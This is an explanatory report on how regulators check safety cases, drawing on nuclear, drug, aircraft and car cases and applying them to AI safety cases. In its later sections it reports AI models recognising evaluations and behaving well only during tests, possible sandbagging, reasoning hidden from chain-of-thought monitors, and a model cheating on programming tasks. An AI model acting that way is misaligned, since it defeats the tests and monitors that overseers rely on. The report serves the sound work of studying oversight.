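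Suppose an inspector did this for Heron, whose developer left the volunteer trial out of its safety case. Before opening the file, she would probably write that she expected evidence about what novices can do with the model's help. She would find none and ask why. She still wouldn't know about the trial, but the developer would have to disclose it, lie, or refuse to answer.

The method depends on how much the inspector knows, and she can lose her independence early. Dallas also suggests that the operator present its case at a meeting to help inspectors understand it faster. An inspector who attends that meeting before making her own list could easily adopt the operator's view of what matters.

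### The deep thin slice

Inspectors first review the highest-level claims and arguments broadly. They then take most of their samples from areas that are important to safety, new, or uncertain, and a few from less important areas.

For a "deep thin slice", the inspector picks a narrow topic and follows it through several levels of references. Suppose the summary report claims that a single fire could not disable both of a reactor's backup pumps. The report cites a fire analysis, which relies on the pumps being far enough apart. The inspector looks for the document that establishes this and finds that an engineer assumed it early in the design and nobody checked. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), since withdrawn, lists this as a common fault, in which an early section makes an unsupported assumption about the distance between two safety systems and later sections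 treat it as a fact.

She can also visit the plant and see where the pumps are. Dallas reminds inspectors that a safety case may describe a condition that the plant never quite reached.

If time is short, inspectors should take fewer samples and examine each one just as thoroughly. When they find a weakness, they should assume it isn't isolated and take more samples, checking these only for the same weakness. Inspectors normally pick the samples. If the operator has to pick them, the inspectors must make sure it can't choose favourable ones.

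Checking a slice of a safety case is a good way to find habitual faults, such as citing reports that don't support the claim, but it can miss an isolated error elsewhere in the document. An inspector who samples by significance would probably catch Heron's false test score, because they would check it first, but might well miss a false statement in an appendix about which version of the model the developer tested.

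### Taking an engineer's word for it

Sometimes an operator's engineer answers a question in a meeting and expects the inspector to believe him. Dallas lets the inspector accept the answer without documents if any of these conditions holds: the matter is not central to the safety case, the statement is too simple to misunderstand, it is a fact and not an opinion, the engineer is competent and authorised to make it from his own knowledge, or earlier inspections have established the point. The inspector then records the assurance with the engineer's name, so that he knows he is responsible for it.

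Requiring only one of the five conditions is lenient, but Dallas sets a stricter rule for anything central to the submission. The operator must supply evidence, if necessary by repeating the work and recording it. Heron's developer might say that its specialists spent weeks trying to get the model's best performance but kept no notes. Since the whole argument depends on that work, a nuclear inspector would make them do it again.

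Inspectors may also reject a submission, and Dallas tells them not to be "unduly reticent" about doing so, though they must give specific reasons and remember that the operator wrote the document for its own staff. They rate formal submissions green, amber or red. They consider withholding permission after an amber rating and withhold it after a red one. If a red-rated safety case was meant to justify keeping a plant running, the guidance calls for an order to shut the plant down.

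The rating applies to the safety case as the operator first submitted it, before ONR helped to improve it. Otherwise an operator could submit poor work, let the inspectors correct it, and end up with a good record.

### A shortfall in a reactor design

In 2009 British inspectors, then part of the Health and Safety Executive, were assessing the EPR, a reactor that the French companies EDF and Areva wanted to build in Britain. They found that its computerised control and safety systems were too closely connected. Nuclear engineers have long held that the systems that run a reactor day to day should be separate from those that shut it down in an emergency, so that one failure can't disable both.

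That November, they published their concern in a joint statement with the French and Finnish nuclear regulators. EDF and Areva changed the design, limiting the connections and adding a backup safety system that did not rely on computers. They did this before construction began in Britain, when changes were still fairly cheap.

The computerised systems were important and fairly new, so the usual sampling rules would have led inspectors to them. The inspectors compared the design with a principle that everyone in the industry already accepted and the companies could hardly dispute, so they did not have to catch the companies in a false statement.

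### The 2026 consultation

ONR is revising the Safety Assessment Principles, which inspectors use to judge safety cases. It consulted on a draft until 18 September and aimed to publish the final version in December 2026. Ministers are among those pressing for simpler rules. The UK government's *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs* cites a taskforce that found nuclear regulation "overly complex" and "bureaucratic".

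The ONR (2026) draft keeps proportionate sampling and independent review. Its main change for inspectors is that they should not ask for further safety improvements when risks are below proposed "Regulatory Focus Levels". These would replace an older set of objectives, and several of the radiation levels would be higher. For people off the site during normal operation, for example, the level would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. For accidents, the level would be a one in a million chance of death per year for any individual.

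It is reasonable for inspectors not to spend time on tiny risks, but the operator normally calculates the risk. If it overlooks a hazard, its estimate will be too low and may fall below the level at which inspectors would press for more. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026) partly deals with this. Inspectors hold back only if the estimate is credible, and they can still examine the reasoning behind it. How well this works will depend on whether they keep making their own lists of hazards for plants that appear very safe.

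In the draft, ONR also asks operators to tell readers where artificial intelligence (AI) has substantially influenced a safety case. ONR itself used AI to help draft the new principles.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that fuel had escaped and touched an exposed part of a very hot air duct. The danger came from the aircraft's original design and later modifications, and had existed for decades.

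Three organisations worked on the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the contractor, did most of the analysis. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. A project team at the Ministry of Defence managed the work and accepted the result.

BAE listed the fire hazard from the duct as Hazard H73 but never assessed it properly. It left about 40% of all the hazards "open" (unresolved) and about 30% "unclassified", and H73 was both. Haddon-Cave found that at the 2004 handover meetings BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained open.

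QinetiQ could have found this out by reading BAE's reports, but it supported the work without reading any of them and sent someone poorly briefed to the most important meeting. The ministry's team had put a fairly junior person in charge with too little supervision, and it too signed the work off without reading the reports carefully. The team then dealt with the open hazards itself and classed the duct fire as "tolerable".

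A very small sampled audit would have exposed the problem. Because 40% of the hazards were open, a random check of five had a 92% chance of including at least one open hazard. Reviewers would have needed no special access or unusual expertise, because the gaps were in the reports BAE had written for its customer.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed this had little reason to read a long report closely. In late 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, but the safety case did not include this warning. Flight crews and maintenance staff might have questioned the analysis but were barely involved in it. According to ONR, operators at the Nimrod's base did not know that the original safety case existed, and the only computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE site.

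ONR points out that the process looked sound on paper and included independent assessment. An AI developer could similarly list an internal review, an outside evaluator and board approval, even if nobody at any stage had read the evidence. A regulator could check whether reviewers had read it by asking each of them what questions they raised and what changed as a result.

Haddon-Cave recommended a new, independent authority to regulate military airworthiness, since the ministry had largely been supervising itself. It set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. He also wanted safety cases to be shorter, easier to understand and written by the people who would use them, and proposed calling them "risk cases" to draw attention to what could go wrong. (Buhl and colleagues mean something different by the term.)

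### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the safety case format itself invites confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers try to show how the system could be unsafe, as traditional hazard analysis does.

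She also found very little evidence that safety cases work. Most of what people had written about them was opinion, or advice on how to prepare one.

Defenders of safety cases accept much of the first criticism. Tim Kelly, a leading developer of the method, published a list of seven traps in 2008, before the Nimrod report. They include the "apologetic safety case", which makes excuses for a design that doesn't work as intended, and diagrams so impressive that nobody questions the argument in them. Kelly also thought organisations too often lacked people with the skill to challenge a safety case.

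The usual reply is that a safety case's authors and reviewers can challenge it themselves. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask authors to search for "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false, and to record how they resolved each one. For Heron, one defeater would be that a person working with the model might succeed where the model alone fails. Similarly, ONR's reviewers form expectations before reading a case, which helps them challenge it.

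These remedies are plausible, but a developer that wants to release its model has little reason to search hard for defeaters, and even if it does, it can still record only the easy ones. Someone with nothing to gain from the release should also look for them.

On effectiveness, defenders of safety cases reply that the alternatives have the same problem. Engineers who follow a detailed standard also rely on an argument that following it makes the system safe, but usually nobody writes that argument down. Rushby has pointed out that airliner software has an excellent record under such standards, although it is hard to say exactly why. This is a fair point about the alternatives, but it isn't evidence for safety cases. British reactors have a good safety record, but so do many reactors in countries that rely more on detailed rules.

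The Nimrod case supports Leveson's account of bias, since the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe before they started. It is weaker evidence against the safety case format, because reviewers would also miss the flaws in a hazard analysis if they didn't read it.

### What an AI reviewer may lack

Nuclear inspectors have strong legal powers. Nobody may operate a nuclear installation in Britain without a licence from ONR, which attaches 36 standard conditions to each one, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026). These conditions let ONR demand copies of safety documents, withhold consent and order a shutdown, so an operator that wants consent has good reason to answer an inspector's questions. The European Commission can demand documents from AI developers and restrict a model, but developers don't need its consent to release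 one. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on developers' cooperation at every stage.

Inspectors can also go to the site and compare the documents with the plant. The AI equivalent would be access to the original test logs and to the version of the model that customers use, including its safeguards, since inspectors would learn very little from touring the data centre.

Giving reviewers of AI safety cases settled engineering standards may be harder than giving them access. Dallas explains that nuclear inspectors usually judge a submission against "relevant good practice", meaning practices that regulators have already examined and found adequate. The inspectors who objected to the EPR could cite an established principle. If a reviewer thought that Heron's developer had tried too few ways of drawing out the model's abilities, she would have less to cite, because no regulator has published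 a decision on how many are enough, and the developer could treat her objection as one expert's opinion.

Nuclear plants change slowly. Operators normally review the whole safety case every ten years and assess modifications as they come up, so an inspector's detailed knowledge of a plant stays useful for a long time. AI developers may replace a model within months and change its safeguards even more often. But some of their testing methods carry over from one model to the next, so a reviewer could examine those methods in depth once, then check at each release whether the developer had followed them and what it had changed.

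## How have drug, aircraft and car regulators checked applicants' tests?

Drug companies, aircraft makers and car makers run most of the tests used to decide whether they can sell a product, as AI developers do. Their regulators have checked those tests in very different ways, but serious faults got past all of them. The US drug regulator reanalyses the data and visits a few of the clinics that produced it. The US aviation regulator relies heavily on approved employees of the manufacturer. Car regulators relied for decades on a laboratory test that followed the same published script every time.

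### Visiting the clinics

FDA statisticians reanalyse the data on individual patients, so a company can't easily hide a bad result by choosing a flattering method of analysis. But the statisticians have to trust that the patients existed and that their doctors recorded what really happened. FDA inspectors therefore visit some of the clinics and hospitals and compare the submitted data with the original records.

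GAO's *Clinical Research* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, explains how the FDA chooses which clinical trial sites to inspect. A new drug application can involve dozens or hundreds of clinical investigators, usually doctors, who each run the trial at one site. The FDA ranks them on 23 risk attributes, including how many patients they enrolled, how well the drug seemed to work there, how many patients died or had severe side effects, and whether anyone has complained. Staff then generally pick three to five to inspect. No law obliges them to inspect any, and they normally have to finish within the ten months the FDA allows itself to review an application.

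The exact share of sites inspected is unknown because the FDA keeps no complete list of trial sites. *OIG Releases Report of FDA's Oversight of Clinical Trials*, from the HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's internal watchdog, puts the share at about 1% for 2000 to 2005. The same office's 2010 report put it at 1.9% for American sites and 0.7% for foreign ones, according to The Rheumatologist. The share can be higher for a prominent product. Inspectors visited nine of the 153 sites in Pfizer's Covid vaccine trial, or about 6%, before the FDA licensed the vaccine, according to a BMJ investigation covered by Medical Xpress (2022).

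More recent figures give the number of inspections, not the share of sites inspected. The FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* lists 609 inspections of clinical investigators, up from 437 in 2021, when the pandemic kept many inspectors at home. The programme carried out more than 1,000 inspections of all kinds in both fiscal 2024 and 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends*.

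Suppose a trial has 100 sites, and the doctors at five of them have made up data. Inspectors who visited four sites at random would have about a 19% chance of visiting at least one of the five. The FDA's ranking therefore has to do much better than chance, which is possible only if fraud tends to leave traces in the numbers the ranking uses.

Routine inspections rarely find anything that the FDA considers serious. *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* (McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney, 2025) counted 2,836 routine inspections between 2017 and 2023, of which nine (0.3%) ended in the category that calls for regulatory action. Nearly all the sites may have been in good order, or the low rate may partly reflect advance notice, because the FDA normally announces these inspections. Most of its serious findings come from inspections prompted by complaints, which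 are normally unannounced. But those inspectors also start with a reason for suspicion, so the difference doesn't show how much advance notice matters.

Inspectors and reviewers also disagree about what is serious. Inspectors recommended the most serious category 26 times, and reviewers at headquarters kept it in only eight of those cases. The reviewers know the whole application, so they are better placed to judge whether a broken rule affected the results. Inspectors told GAO they were frustrated when reviewers downgraded problems they had found. The Justice Department made similar judgements about errors in surveillance applications, but it was judging its own side's work. The FDA's leniency is easier to trust because the FDA isn't the applicant.

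### A fraud that inspectors found

In 2001 the FDA asked Aventis for a large safety study of its new antibiotic, Ketek, because the agency worried that the drug might damage the liver. Aventis enrolled more than 24,000 patients at over 1,800 sites in less than four months. FDA inspectors started with the sites that had enrolled the most patients. In October 2002 they found so much wrong at the largest site, which had enrolled 407 patients, that they referred the case to criminal investigators. The doctor in charge later pleaded guilty to fraud and went to prison.

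A statistician could probably have noticed some of the warning signs without visiting the clinic. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud* (2008), the record of a congressional hearing, the site reported no side effects in its first 300 patients, although both drugs in the study were known to cause some. Every patient had reportedly taken all the medication, and the doctor had enrolled many patients within a short time while her office was closed for lunch. Someone had to visit the clinic to see other signs, such as forged signatures on consent forms and entries in different coloured inks, because they were in paper records kept there.

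Inspectors eventually visited eight sites. They found serious problems with the data at four and an unqualified investigator at a fifth, according to a letter the Senate Committee on Finance (2007) sent the FDA about the committee's own investigation. The FDA's inspection division then concluded that it couldn't trust any of the study's data, although it had inspected less than half a percent of the sites and had picked large ones. It based this conclusion on failures in monitoring rather than on a statistical projection. The company and its contractor had been responsible for monitoring every site and had missed the problems the inspectors found. The division saw no reason to think the monitoring had worked better at the other 1,800 sites. Sampling can therefore be a useful way to test a check that covers a whole submission, since a few failures can discredit the check everywhere.

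The contractor had sent a monitor, Ann Marie Cisneros, to the largest site in February 2002, eight months before the FDA's visit. She noticed problems and was worried enough to call the ethics board that was supposed to protect the patients. According to the chairman of the House hearing, the board did nothing, and Aventis, the contractor and the board all knew of misconduct before the FDA found it. Federal prosecutors declined to charge Aventis. They thought a conviction was unlikely because the FDA hadn't relied on the study when it approved the drug.

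The FDA also did not share its inspectors' findings with people who needed them. In January 2003 it presented the study to its outside advisers without telling them that it was investigating the data, and they recommended approval, according to Senator Grassley's office (*Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study*). The FDA first asked Aventis for more information. When it approved Ketek in 2004, it relied mainly on reports of side effects from countries where doctors were already prescribing the drug. Such reports are a weak substitute for a trial because many side effects go unreported. In 2007, after reports of liver damage, the FDA withdrew its approval for two of the drug's three uses.

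FDA staff told the Senate investigators that advisory meetings should wait until the agency has settled any doubts about the data. Later reforms have mostly made it easier for the FDA to choose and reach trial sites. Since 2018 many companies have submitted details of their clinical investigators in a standard electronic format, which lets the FDA rank the investigators sooner. The FDA finalised its guidance on the format in December 2024, and the format was due to become compulsory two years later.

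Congress has also let the FDA demand records before an inspection or instead of one. This helps when inspectors can't travel, but of the 15 inspectors GAO interviewed, nine preferred to inspect in person and none preferred to work remotely. Some pointed out that a clinic has time to edit documents or write new ones before it replies.

### A fraud that an insider reported

At Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, the false data came from the company itself. In 2008 the FDA barred about 30 of its drugs from the United States over manufacturing problems at plants in India. A year later the agency accused the company of falsifying data and test results in its applications, Business Standard reported. The government's information originally came from Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive, according to his lawyer in the Associated Press's *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty*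 (2013). Thakur said he went to the authorities only after the company failed to correct the problems.

Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges in 2013. The company paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013).

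A generic drug needs less evidence than a new one. Its maker usually has to show only that the body absorbs it in the same way as the original. The company may submit just one or two studies of this, so inspectors can't compare many sites to find an outlier. GAO found that in 2024 the FDA's regulations for these studies still didn't require basic practices such as keeping records and following the study plan. An inspector who noticed missing records might be unable to cite a serious violation. The FDA had started to revise the rules.

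### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't examine every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees make many of the required safety findings on its behalf, a practice called delegated certification. These engineers know the design better than most officials could, and a company couldn't easily hide a test from people who work beside the testers. But the applicant pays them, and at the time of the 737 MAX Boeing also selected them.

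The FAA approved the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another in Ethiopia the following March, killing 157. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

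Boeing originally designed its MCAS software for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided what training pilots needed said they did not. The training officials let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An international panel that the FAA convened after the crashes found that the certification documents included no evaluation of MCAS as a complete system. A reviewer who sampled those documents could have found each one accurate and still not understood what the software could do.

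Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS sound unimportant, because it was selling the aircraft on the promise that pilots of older 737s would need little new training. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report by the committee's Democratic staff, describes a 2013 decision to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing employees feared that calling it new would mean more certification work and training. A Boeing employee who acted for the FAA agreed with the plan.

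The committee concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots, and that the FAA's oversight was "grossly insufficient". In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing accepted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for training. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

Boeing's safety argument also assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that if MCAS activated wrongly, pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing had not given this test result to the FAA.

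Boeing ran other simulator tests, but the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found in 2019 that they moved the tail as MCAS would without simulating the sensor failure that would have caused the movement. The test pilots therefore had only the moving tail to deal with, while the crews in the two crashes also had several warnings going off at once, including a shaking control column. Nobody had tested whether ordinary pilots could cope with the failure as it would occur in flight. Heron's test has the same weakness, because it measures the model working alone, while the safety case is about a person using it.

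Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the controls without the pilot's command. The FAA approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, and supervisors who put improper pressure on them face penalties. The FAA must also review the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before delegating the decision on that feature.

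That last rule directly addresses the four-second assumption. The FAA could delegate the detailed engineering and still judge for itself whether people will behave as the engineers expect. But manufacturers still employ the delegates, and officials can review an assumption only if they notice that the design depends on it.

### Volkswagen's diesels

Car regulators have used a more objective test. A technician puts the car on rollers in a laboratory and drives it through a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. Because every car follows the same pattern, regulators can compare the results and manufacturers can't pick an easy route. Engineers also know exactly what the car will be doing at each second of the test.

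In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them around California. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, had paid for the work to show European legislators that diesels could be clean, according to a timeline by the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019). The researchers weren't looking for fraud. The contract was worth about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

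*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that, on the road, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that both were Volkswagens. In the California regulator's laboratory, the same two cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, both below the limit of about 0.043.

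Thompson and colleagues had already ruled out some innocent explanations for the high emissions. They had checked all three cars for fault codes and found none. The engines were warm on the road, which should have made them cleaner than in a test with a cold start. The third car emitted about ten times the limit on a hilly route but met the standard on every other type of route, so high emissions weren't inevitable in ordinary driving.

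The choice of route also affected the results. On a long drive between California and Washington State, the second car averaged six times the emissions limit. But it fell below the limit on flat stretches of motorway with the cruise control on, so testers could have missed the problem on a short drive in easy conditions.

The researchers limited their conclusions to the three cars, and a gap between laboratory and road emissions doesn't by itself prove cheating. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and, in December 2014, recalled cars for a repair meant to fix the problem. California's regulator tested repaired cars and found that many still emitted too much. The regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then refused to approve the 2016 models until Volkswagen explained why. On 3 September 2015, nearly 16 months after the university submitted its report, Volkswagen engineers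 admitted that the cars contained a "defeat device".

According to the EPA's notice of violation, the device was software that used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure to detect whether the car was being tested. It turned the emission controls fully on during a test and made them much less effective on the road.

Volkswagen's cars weren't the only ones that did badly outside the laboratory. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips in 15 modern diesels from Europe and the United States, and found average emissions of about seven times the European limit. The West Virginia researchers later tested other makes. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars* (Besch, Chalagalla and Carder) reports emissions of 4 to 8 times the US standard for 2015 Jeeps in town and country driving, and up to about 25 times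 for Ram 1500 pickup trucks on highways. A car that engineers design around the laboratory test can pollute just as much as one with software that detects the test.

European officials had been working on a road test before the scandal. Since September 2017, new models in the EU have had to pass one with portable instruments on board, although at first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. Authorities later began testing samples of customers' cars, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to pass with a specially prepared vehicle. In the United States, a week after announcing the violation, the EPA told manufacturers that it might add tests in any conditions a driver could reasonably expect to meet, without telling them which conditions it would use.

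### Tests that a product can recognise

Checking Volkswagen's paperwork would not have exposed the fraud, because the laboratory results were genuine. Repeating the test was useful only if the conditions changed, because the cars also passed at California's laboratory, which was independent and competent.

In the earlier example, a single pass raised the reviewer's confidence in Heron from 50% to 83%, because a safe model passed 95% of the time and an unsafe one only 20%. If an unsafe model could recognise the test and behave well during it, it too might pass 95% of the time. The reviewer's confidence would then stay at 50% after one pass or a hundred, even if the developer had registered each test carefully and reported the scores honestly. AI models sometimes recognise evaluations, as Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being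 Evaluated* (2025).

Most products will detect tests more often than an ordinary car does but less often than Volkswagen's did. If an unsafe model recognised half of its tests and passed the rest at the usual rate, it would pass about 58% of the time, and one pass would raise the reviewer's confidence to about 62%. A reviewer therefore needs a rough estimate of how often the product detects a test before she can judge how much a pass should raise her confidence.

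Regulators can respond by varying their tests and keeping the details secret, as the EPA did. They can also look at what a product does in ordinary use, when there is no test to detect. For an AI model, this would mean examining a sample of real customer conversations, with privacy protections. It would work best for fairly common harms that can be put right afterwards. A car maker can recall diesels that pollute too much, but a recall would come too late if an auditor found that Heron had helped a customer make a virus.

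### Which check found the fault?

| Case | What exposed the fault | Who had known earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Ketek | FDA inspectors compared records at the largest trial site | The contractor's monitor, who told the ethics board |
| Ranbaxy | An insider went to the authorities | Company managers, according to the insider |
| 737 MAX | Two crashes, after which investigators obtained internal records | Boeing employees, and some FAA staff in part |
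| Volkswagen | Outsiders tested the cars on the road | Volkswagen engineers |

Original records were enough to expose the Ketek fraud because the fraud was in the records and inspectors had the right to see them. The records of Volkswagen's laboratory tests were correct, so checking them would have helped little. In the Boeing case, the most useful record, the ten-second simulator result, existed for years, but the officials who needed it didn't know to ask for it.

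The researchers needed only three cars, portable instruments and a modest budget to test emissions independently, without an informant or access to the company's files. But they could not determine from their measurements why emissions were so high, and Volkswagen disputed the cause for more than a year. California's repeat tests kept pressure on Volkswagen, but the company had a much stronger reason to explain itself once regulators refused to approve its next models.

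In every case, someone inside the company or working for it knew about the problem before the regulator did. Insiders can reveal a test that an auditor wouldn't think to request, and they often know whether a false statement was deliberate. But regulators can't rely on insiders to come forward, and some who knew about these faults never did. Cisneros did report the problem, but to an ethics board that didn't act on it.

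An employee of Heron's developer could likewise reveal the missing volunteer trial. Outsiders could also run their own volunteer trial without knowing that the developer had already done one. If their volunteers got noticeably further with Heron's help, the regulator would learn the most important fact that the safety case had left out.

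## What have outside reviewers found in AI developers' safety cases?

Outside reviewers have found vague claims, weak inferences and a miscounted survey answer in AI developers' safety arguments. They rarely had the records needed to catch a false test result. The most harmful false statement was a simple claim that a test environment had no internet access, and nobody noticed the error for about six months.

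### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if it had such goals. This is an inability argument, like Heron's, so DeepMind did not have to prove that the model's goals were good, which would have been harder.

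DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had two abilities. It would need as much stealth as the most skilled humans, because people oversee its work, and some situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and how its developer runs and monitors it. DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded from the results that Gemini fell short.

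*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four months' work for one person. DeepMind clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents. They searched for defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail, using the approach from Assurance 2.0, a method Robin Bloomfield had helped to devise.

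The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the argument, setting it out clearly and releasing the tests for others to use. Few public justifications for frontier models are as open about their reasoning or possible weaknesses. DeepMind had already raised 10 of the 20 doubts that the reviewers listed about the argument's logic.

### Gaps in the DeepMind case

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. In another paper it left the threshold for society to decide, so the reviewers counted harm as severe if it involved losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They couldn't tell whether the top claim covered the model alone or also the tools, memory and monitoring software around it. DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.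 The top claim covered every kind of severe harm, but the argument dealt only with scheming.

The reviewers then disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. DeepMind had argued by analogy that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. But in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 bad software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a bad change got past the usual controls without anyone hiding it.

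These examples weaken the premise but don't quite refute it. Knight's loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, and both cases were accidents, whereas DeepMind was worried about deliberate sabotage. Still, if a company's checks let a disastrous mistake through, they would probably also let through a deliberate change that looked like a mistake.

Some of DeepMind's citations did not support its claims. DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" for its premise about human oversight, but the reviewers found no formal threat model or worked example in the paper, only a short paragraph containing the analogy. It also claimed expert consensus that situational awareness is necessary and cited two works, but one of them also describes ways a model can go wrong without it. The reviewers needed no help from DeepMind to find these faults, since anyone can check the cited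 sources.

The tests were also less varied than their number suggests. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind's claim much support. In another, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection, which if anything counts against the claim. The reviewers thought the results were moderately good evidence that Gemini lacked the skills the tests measured, but weak evidence that it lacked the skills that matter in real use. Heron's safety case makes a similar leap, from a model working alone to a person using it.

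The team also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. In one, they objected that DeepMind had acknowledged that a model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly on the tests, but had done nothing to rule it out. In another, they challenged the comparison with human employees, since an AI system can work faster than people and produce more than they can realistically review. In the last, they argued that test scores can't justify a deployment on their own, because the scores don't show that the developer controls later changes to the model, protects its testing software from tampering or would put safety before a launch date.

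The reviewers could not check many things from public documents. They had no log of hazards, no model of the system in use, and no details of who oversaw it or who could shut it down. They could criticise the choice of tests, but they had no internal logs to check the scores against.

It was also unclear whether DeepMind had intended the safety case as research or had used it to decide on a release. The reviewers applied the standard for a release decision. The gaps are serious by that standard, but a research paper doesn't need a hazard log. DeepMind cited the safety case in the document it published about Gemini 2.5 Pro, so readers could reasonably have thought it was more than research.

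The team members noticed many of the main problems when they first read the paper individually. They wrote that with closer contact, they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing material. A regulator could probably save much of those four months by having experienced people do a short reading first.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had much better access when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, which serve much the same purpose as safety cases. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had argued that these models posed very little risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR read the report without redactions, along with a critique by another Anthropic team and samples of test data. It also asked Anthropic to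 confirm a checklist of assumptions.

One of those assumptions turned out to be doubtful. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out of the chain of thought, and the monitors will miss it. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

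METR agreed that the risk was low. During the review, its objections fell from six significant and 17 minor to three significant and nine minor, largely because Anthropic revised the report. METR acknowledged that it had wanted to test whether the company's checklist answers were honest by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had managed to interview only one. It also said it couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into the newer models.

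METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". Its first major objection was that the model might recognise Anthropic's artificial tests, which would make its good behaviour in them less reassuring. The second was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities, since it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR had found the model cheating in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks, and suspected that Anthropic's assessment had missed other bad behaviour.

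Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and revised the report, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. Anthropic also privately disclosed that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at sabotage than the published result implied. This made METR slightly less worried about the result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

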